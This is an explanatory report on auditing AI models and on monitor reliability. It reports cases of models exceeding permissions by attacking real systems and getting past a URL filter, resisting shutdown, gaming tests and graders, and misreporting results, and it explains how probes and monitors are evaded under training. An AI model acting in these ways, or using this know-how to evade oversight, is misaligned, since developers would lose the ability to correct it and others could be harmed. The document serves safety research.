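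There is also evidence that Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, it misbehaved no more often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved even in test situations that could just as easily occur in real use, where it had no way to know it was being tested. Evaluation awareness therefore probably explains only some of the improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the newer model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the effects on its behaviour have been modest.

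### Suspicion that a model does not write down

Auditors also need to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but its output doesn't show this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this for Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text descriptions. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the descriptions for those tokens. If any of the 50 indicated that Claude thought it was in a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing test awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

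In one test, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts from another test, of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai. The 26% is less worrying than it sounds, because a model can recognise a coding benchmark without suspecting that its ethics are being tested.

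Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It should be low in real use, and it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six tests. They then rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

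These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but the percentages mean little on their own. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. Reading more tokens would raise this figure. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The 50 tokens rarely fell in the short passage where the model mentioned a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to that passage often showed no sign of awareness.

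### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

A description of a model's activations is better evidence when it leads auditors to something they can check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

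The researchers found the same pattern in transcripts where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer early on and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be trying to identify the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their conclusion doesn't depend on whether every description was accurate.

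A second case looked like deception. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 had been instructed to report results accurately, but it reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contributed to an output. Both numbers had influenced the answer, but the model's own calculation had more influence.

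The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from more strongly than their claim about intent. The method's failures in the blackmail test also show that the absence of references to deception is only weak evidence that the model had no plan to deceive.

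### Searching for an objective that researchers planted

Nobody knows what there is to find in an ordinary audit, so Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. The model sought high scores from reward models, which rate a model's answers during training. It first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

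Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a fourth with only black-box access and no training data did not. One failure is little evidence, and the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the model's internals from that of having its training data. Later automated experiments suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Software agents could solve the task with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the Oxford documents.

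Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same hidden objective to test natural language autoencoders. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original experiment. They trained the autoencoder only on general text. To succeed, the agent had to show that the audited model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just list its odd habits. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the added chocolate, read descriptions of the model's activations, and found a reference to "known reward model biases".

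Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. If repeated audits were independent, ten attempts with a 13% success rate would have a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% for a 3% rate. But the benchmark graded reports against a known answer, while in a real audit somebody would have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

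The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned from the Oxford documents too. When a description mentioned reward-model biases, that knowledge could have come partly from the autoencoder's own weights. Such a description would still help an auditor find out what the model had learned, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model was thinking when it wrote the recipe.

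Searching the right data could work at least as well. Agents that could search the early training data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no added benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the early data, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder did help these agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, though it did not help them find many more of those habits.

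### Why written reasoning reveals less than it did

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to read the reasoning it wrote before acting. This works best when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps. The findings Lindsey reported on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are therefore a concern for auditors, because more of what they want to know can go unwritten.

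Models may do some important reasoning without writing much of it down. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and doubted that it applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or evaluation awareness. For example, a model might detect that an email looks staged in a single step, whereas planning a complicated fraud may take many.

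A model may also omit reasoning that it could easily have written down. During training, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its output didn't explain why, but descriptions of its activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader.

Developers can accidentally make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training rewards or penalises the contents of that reasoning, a model may learn to leave out bad plans without giving them up. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that software errors caused it in a fraction of the company's training runs. This was one reason the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026.

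White-box evidence is more valuable in these circumstances because a model has to compute its answer in its activations whether or not it writes down the steps, but it is also harder to interpret. When Anthropic investigated its models' behaviour in that year's cybersecurity incidents, it still trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than activations, because researchers had less experience with activations.

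### What investigators learned from the 2026 incidents

Four Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises, though their instructions said they had no internet access. In July, Anthropic published its first account, covering three of the incidents. It attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models had often written that the systems were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

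The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The investigators showed the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. The model could therefore recognise real evidence, but something about its situation had biased its interpretation.

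The investigators tested what would have stopped the model by editing the transcript just before it committed to publishing the package, then running it again from there. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

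Another experiment suggests that part of the cause was the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. When the investigators reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. When they put the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time.

The activations might show whether Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about what it wrote. One tool measured how closely its activations resembled those that usually come before particular words. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The investigators also used a natural language autoencoder on 234 actions in which the model had explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment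 was real, although the surrounding text did not question the simulation.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. There is good reason to be cautious about the 19%, because the environment was real. A description that called a payment page "real" might have reflected the model's hidden belief, but the autoencoder could also have inferred that the page was real from its familiar details.

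The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), repeated descriptions consistently referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But in these answers the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, so the descriptions might have summarised the text rather than revealed a hidden motive.

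Answers from an unreleased research model allowed a better comparison. Of 300 answers, 225 included a statement that the model would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued with the task. The investigators found a consistent sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped. This comparison may have been too small to be informative. If it used only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, and the signs were equally common in both groups, there would be a 48% chance of finding none in the smaller group.

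Reading activations was less important for Claude Opus 4.7 because the model wrote openly that its target was a real company. But it treated the company as part of the exercise. It interacted with the company's systems in 69% of runs, and in 67% when given more proof that the company was real. A notice on one of those systems saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. The investigators could therefore establish without looking inside the model that its key mistake was about permission.

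Training experiments gave the clearest evidence about a deeper cause. Anthropic had developed exercises that set the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting that the task was impossible. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. The investigators later compared two versions trained from the same starting point, scoring biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. The starting version averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, though it found no single root cause.

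Biased reasoning can mislead monitors as well as investigators. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

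### What a clean audit can and cannot show

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had not included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic later built simulations with these features, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. These figures may be too high, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But they suggest that the pre-release audit missed the problem because it did not test these conditions, not because the behaviour was rare under them.

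Testing more ordinary tasks would probably not have helped. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of evaluation and training found no other incident as severe as the four already known. An audit of a few thousand random tasks from such a collection would almost certainly have found no incident that severe.

If a model never misbehaves in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 tests. This holds only for situations like those in the tests, and only if the model would behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

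Evaluation awareness can also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it suspected a test. In the simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that does harm only because it correctly recognises a simulation may be safe in real use, but one that looks for excuses may reach the same conclusion when the targets are real, as Mythos 5 did. Auditors could suppress a model's belief that it is in a simulation and see whether the harmful actions stop, but they would have to allow for the same side effects as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

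A clean audit is more convincing if the model still behaves well under this kind of steering and with more realistic prompts. Finding nothing suspicious in the activations adds less, because the result can depend on which layer is read. In the hidden-objective experiment, the output of an autoencoder reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, but the output of one reading a layer just before the middle did. Auditors of a new model do not know which layer to read. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on audits alone, and has added monitors that stop a training or evaluation run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

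## What happens to a monitor when it is optimised against

Developers usually measure a monitor's accuracy on data not chosen to defeat it. That accuracy may fall when an attacker searches for inputs the monitor misses, or when a training process rewards a model for behaviour the monitor misses. Researchers found this weakness in explanations of image classifiers years before developers ran probes on chatbot traffic.

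### Explanations that change while the answer stays the same

One way to explain an image classifier's answer is to calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and map the pixels that matter most. In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference. The classifier gave the same label, but the map highlighted a different part of the picture.

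A score that depends on only two pixels shows how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₁) + x₂.

The middle term never contributes more than 0.01 to the score, but it has a large effect on the slope. The slope for the first pixel is 1 + cos(100x₁), which is 2 when x₁ = 0 and falls to 0 when x₁ is about 0.03. The slope for the second pixel is always 1. Changing the first pixel by 3% of its range therefore makes it go from seeming more important than the second to seeming irrelevant, while the score changes by only 0.03. Both maps are calculated correctly, but neither is a good guide to what the classifier relies on across many pictures.

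In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues found a similar problem with feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate one neuron as strongly as possible so that researchers can guess what it detects. The team modified networks so that the visualisations showed unrelated pictures while the networks still handled ordinary photographs much as before. They also found that unmodified networks process these artificial images differently from photographs, so a visualisation can mislead even without tampering.

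Attackers can evade internal monitors of language models too. The Gemini probes missed about two in five requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

### When training removes what a probe catches

Training can make a monitor fail even without an attacker. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes (attempts at a task) are bad, and a probe catches 9.5 of those 10 on average. If training removes exactly the episodes the probe catches, 90 good episodes and 0.5 bad ones remain. The share of bad episodes falls from 10% to 0.5/90.5, or about 0.55%, but the unchanged probe catches none of the bad episodes that remain, so its detection rate drops from 95% to zero.

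A developer who still trusts the old detection rate will be far too confident. If a probe catches a share s of bad episodes and flags none of n episodes, the upper limit on the rate of bad episodes rises from the 3/n of a clean audit to 3/(ns). For s = 0.95 and n = 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, but the true rate in the example is about 17 times higher. If s = 0, the absence of flags sets no limit.

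Penalising detected behaviour can therefore reduce real harm but also destroy the evidence needed to tell whether any harm remains. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much harm the remaining bad episodes could cause. If a bad episode means a badly written program, reducing the rate from 10% to 0.55% is well worth the loss of a probe. If one bad episode could be an attack on a hospital's computers, a developer might prefer a model whose faults are still visible, because nobody would release it by mistake.

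The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the missed episodes stay rare. If cheating earns more reward than honest work, further training will make undetected cheating more common. If each round of training doubles the odds of a bad episode, starting from 0.5 to 90, the odds after five rounds are 16 to 90. The probe still flags nothing, even though 15% of episodes are now bad, more than at the beginning.

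### A penalty that changed how a model cheated

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with reward hacking, which means gaming the score instead of doing the task. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the code that tested its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the rule against using a number twice, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

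Without a penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. With a penalty, it never replaced the test, but it deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training began. The size of the penalty made little difference. The model still cheated less often than without a penalty, but the monitor could not detect any of this cheating, so a developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model was honest.

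A simpler experiment shows that none of this requires a plan to deceive. Ward and colleagues asked a tiny model questions such as what colour a banana is, and gave it a small bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor didn't flag "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model began to use "indeed" consistently, because that word still earned the bonus.

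The researchers built clear-cut blind spots into these monitors, and a probe's mistakes may be harder for a model to learn. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) examined training against deception probes in a coding task where models naturally learned to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models remained honest, while others continued to deceive, either with activations that no longer triggered the probe or with outputs that it did not recognise as deceptive. If a probe stops detecting deception, any of these three outcomes could be the reason.

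Probes can also fail without any penalty, because ordinary training changes how a model represents things. In *The Probe Went Silent*, the blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) points to an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. After standard training on the coding task, which did not reward the model for avoiding the probes, the AUC of probes built from other kinds of data fell from 0.991 to 0.376. AUC is the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and anything lower is worse than guesswork.

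Such drift isn't inevitable. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, describes a monitor that uses a few variables to track how a model's activations change over the course of an answer. The monitor was built on an early version of a coding model, without any of the model's own hacks as examples, and it still detected reward hacking after further training had made hacking more common. That training amplified the hacking but did not penalise the model for being detected, so the result is evidence about drift more than about evasion. Qu also used the variables to guide training, which reduced hacking and produced more honest solutions than unguided training.

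Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have the same weakness. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that these monitors could catch reward hacking much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model. But a model may learn to leave its bad plans out of its reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced this concealment in open models and argues that probes can still find what the reasoning no longer reveals.

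### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), published in September, describes probes for much larger models. The researchers began with simple artificial examples of code and calculated a direction in the space of activations,

v = (average activation when cheating) − (average activation when honest).

To check what the direction represented, they looked for the internet text whose activations lay furthest along it. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. These passages have little in common with the coding examples except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to those examples.

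Goodfire tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. The behaviour counted as reward hacking included copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests. A narrower definition would probably give lower rates, since a programmer can think about hidden tests without cheating.

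Goodfire reports that the probes detected hacking "quite effectively", generalised well beyond their training data, and caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed. The last finding shows the probes add information, but not that they are more accurate overall, because they could miss cases that the language models catch.

A simpler baseline is to check the model's work for obvious tampering. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares such a check with activation readers on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose shortcuts were almost all edits to the test file. The best activation reader scored 0.939, where 1 is perfect. A rule that flagged any edited test scored 0.942, and the combined version of the detector scored 0.987. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, also reports that simple output checks matched nearly perfect probes in a toy setting.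 Probes should have a greater advantage when cheating leaves no evidence in the finished work, as when a model copies a solution from memory.

Goodfire used these probes only to detect hacking, not to train models. It was still researching how to use their flags to reduce hacking or prevent models from learning it. In earlier work on hallucinations, Goodfire trained a model with probes but ran them on a frozen copy of it. The model in training could not lower its score by changing its own activations, because the probes used only the frozen copy's. The model could in principle still learn to write false answers that the frozen copy represented as true. The frozen copy must also process every answer, so the extra computation is no longer negligible.

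Goodfire wrote in September that reward hacking did not seem to be improving. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Goodfire's figures are for open models, so both claims could be right. A lower measured rate is more convincing if the developers did not train against the same kind of detector that the evaluators used.

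### Keeping a monitor out of training

The most direct way to preserve evidence is to keep at least one monitor out of training. In the 100-episode example, a second probe with the same 95% detection rate but independent errors would catch 0.475 of the remaining 0.5 bad episodes. It would correctly flag about 52 in 10,000 episodes, enough to show that the first probe had stopped working. A second probe trained on the same examples might miss all the bad episodes that the first one missed.

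The drawback is that developers can't use the held-out monitor to correct the model, even when it flags something serious. They must also avoid using it repeatedly to choose between versions. If every version is bad and the monitor passes a bad one 5% of the time, a developer who keeps retraining has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass in 20 tries. Retraining until a version passes selects for evasion, even though the monitor's score is never part of the reward.

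Ward and colleagues propose a way to use a monitor in training without penalising the attempts it flags. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to each layer of the model. Training adjusts both sets after an unflagged attempt, but only the second set after a flagged one. The developers delete the second set when training ends. Flagged cheating still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to cheating that the monitor misses.

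In the number game, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts when it had both sets of neurons. Deleting the second set reduced every kind of cheating to nearly zero, including the kinds the monitor could not detect. When cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers let every attempt adjust both sets and then deleted the second, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so deleting neurons was not enough by itself.

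GRAFT needs extra neurons and, in this experiment, a separate set of training tasks without loopholes, which developers may not have. For the tiny model, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead penalised flagged answers from the version without the second set, so the monitor still partly determined the reward. They acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they tested only small models and simple monitors.

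### Fixing causes, combining monitors and retesting

Developers can also treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Goodfire suggests pausing a training run and looking for broken environments or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. If all 10 bad episodes come from one faulty test, the 9.5 that the probe catches will lead developers to it. Repairing the test, unlike applying a penalty, will also stop the cheating that the probe missed.

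Investigation takes skilled people's time and may delay training, and it is harder when the cause is a general pressure rather than a broken test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. But even this response gradually makes the probe somewhat less useful if developers repair only the faults it points to, because the faults it misses will make up a growing share of those that remain.

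Another option is to combine monitors whose errors differ, as Anthropic did with a probe and a language model in its misuse filter. If two monitors each miss 5% of bad episodes independently, both will miss 0.25%. Penalising everything that either one catches would leave 0.025 bad episodes out of the original 10, a rate of about 0.03%. But if each monitor also wrongly flags 1% of the 90 good episodes, training will penalise about 1.8 of them instead of 0.9, which may discourage honest solutions. Neither monitor will detect the bad episodes that remain.

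Because ordinary training can make a probe fail, developers need to retest it after every training run. Each test requires new bad episodes that they found without the probe's help. If the probe catches all 60 bad episodes in a test, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of bad episodes. When 10% of episodes are bad, reviewers would have to read about 600 to find 60. If training succeeds in reducing that rate to 0.55%, they would have to read almost 11,000.

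In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this shortage in spam and honesty detection. When they had only a few examples of the target behaviour, adding many examples without it usually worked better than training on equal numbers of each. This makes it easier to retrain a probe, but testing it still requires enough examples of the behaviour. Developers can produce more by instructing a model to cheat, but those examples may not resemble the cheating that remains after training.

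## How the strength of safeguards shapes release and access

A developer with a finished model can release it to everyone, restrict it to certain users or hold it back. By then, the model's monitors may have lost accuracy during training, and attackers have barely begun to test its filters. The choice depends on what the model could help a malicious person do, how well the safeguards would stop that person, and whether the model might do harm without a malicious user.

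### From test results to a decision

A model's capabilities determine how strong its safeguards need to be. A model that can't explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't need a filter to block that explanation. Some developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance and commit to particular protections for any model that crosses one. In 2025, Anthropic applied one such rule, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To show that it met the standard, the company cited red-teaming of earlier classifiers, tests of the classifiers it was about to release, and evidence about how well it could respond to newly discovered jailbreaks.

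The word "robust" leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose that people make a serious attempts to misuse a model, that each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability s, and that each success adds harm h. The expected harm is

a · s · h.

Red-teaming gives a rough estimate of s, but a and h are mostly guesswork. The formula still shows why a safeguard that was good enough for one model may be inadequate for the next. If a successful attacker can do ten times as much damage with the new model, s has to fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the expected harm the same.

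Misalignment is harder to handle by restricting access, because a misaligned model can do harm while working for an honest user. It can also do harm before release, during internal use or testing. Developers use new models in their own research, so Anthropic reviews a model before its staff begin using it widely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during tests. Those models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with the released versions, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do.

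### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* lists the three dangers the report considers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three and consists of eight claims, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

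Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. A claim like this has to rest on capability tests, such as tests of how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning.

Claim 2 holds that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low, though the known cases are not trivial. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that several Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems in an environment they shared by mistake. They shut down other agents using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Another agent was told to collect data from a web page but had no permission to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first request, it split the address into fragments that the filter did not recognise, and in its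 written reasoning it described this as a harmless connection test.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to confirm that the second agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. These tools often invent details, but the split address supported the same conclusion. Anthropic called the behaviour clearly unacceptable. The argument for claim 2 is therefore that the known faults are unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, even if the models sometimes behave badly.

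Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which is both pervasive (present in most situations) and unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support it:

- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
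- The alignment assessment, which includes audits, makes it unlikely.

None of the four pieces of evidence is strong enough on its own to support the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment (odds of 1 to 4), and each of the other three pieces cuts the odds to a third. The final odds are 1 to 108, or about 0.9%. If the other three share a flaw and together count as only one piece of evidence, the odds are 1 to 12, or about 8%. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could produce this sort of flaw, since its behavior would affect both the audit and Anthropic's beliefs about earlier models.

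Claim 4 is that the expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low. The 2026 incidents make this claim harder for Anthropic to defend, because Mythos 5 had passed its pre-release audit but misbehaved badly under a combination of conditions that the audit had left out.

Claims 5 and 6 cover what happens if a model does misbehave. Anthropic considers its defences likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown, pervasive misalignment. The defences include monitors that review transcripts afterwards, isolated environments, reviews of code changes, security for the model's weights, and classifiers that block actions. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, since a monitor that reads a transcript the next day can't undo it. It also makes a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging",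 in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, without any single act that would reveal it. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside customers' use than from its own use. This is plausible, because an agent inside the company may work on the code and training data for future models.

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor, poses little risk.

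Claim 1 matters a lot because a model good at concealment could defeat both the audit and the monitors. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a dangerous model passes the audit, and that the monitors would stop 70% of dangerous models. If the two safeguards failed independently, the remaining risk would be 2% × 0.3, or 0.6%. But the dangerous models that pass an audit are likely to be good at concealment. If the monitors stop only 10% of those, the risk is 1.8%, three times as high.

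Anthropic lists this problem among its limitations. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, a change it attributed to greater uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity settings. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February had framed the danger more narrowly, as sabotage, and relied on prior expectations and an alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic argued in more detail but with less confidence, which is reasonable after a year in which the models did things that no audit had predicted.

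### What outsiders could check

A company that profits from a release has an interest in finding that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review on these terms can find gaps in the reasoning but can't establish whether the underlying experiments were sound.

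A later review was based on much better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That disagreement matters because the threshold is supposed to trigger precautions before the risk becomes high.

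Preparing for outside review can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

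The Risk Report also disclosed a lapse in the safeguards against misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, since Anthropic has some idea of who they are. But the filter's red-teaming results did not apply to those 133 million conversations. For example, a classifier that catches 95% of attacks but runs on only 90% of traffic would catch 85.5% of attacks overall, if attacks were spread evenly.

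thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but came away moderately reassured, partly because Anthropic had chosen to publish them. The blogger had expected mistakes at least this bad. That judgement assumes the company has not left out anything worse, which readers cannot check.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers one model under two names, with different safeguards, because the text of a request often doesn't show whether a criminal or a security professional is asking. When it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The first users received it through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic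 runs with the US government.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) extended the arrangement that November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

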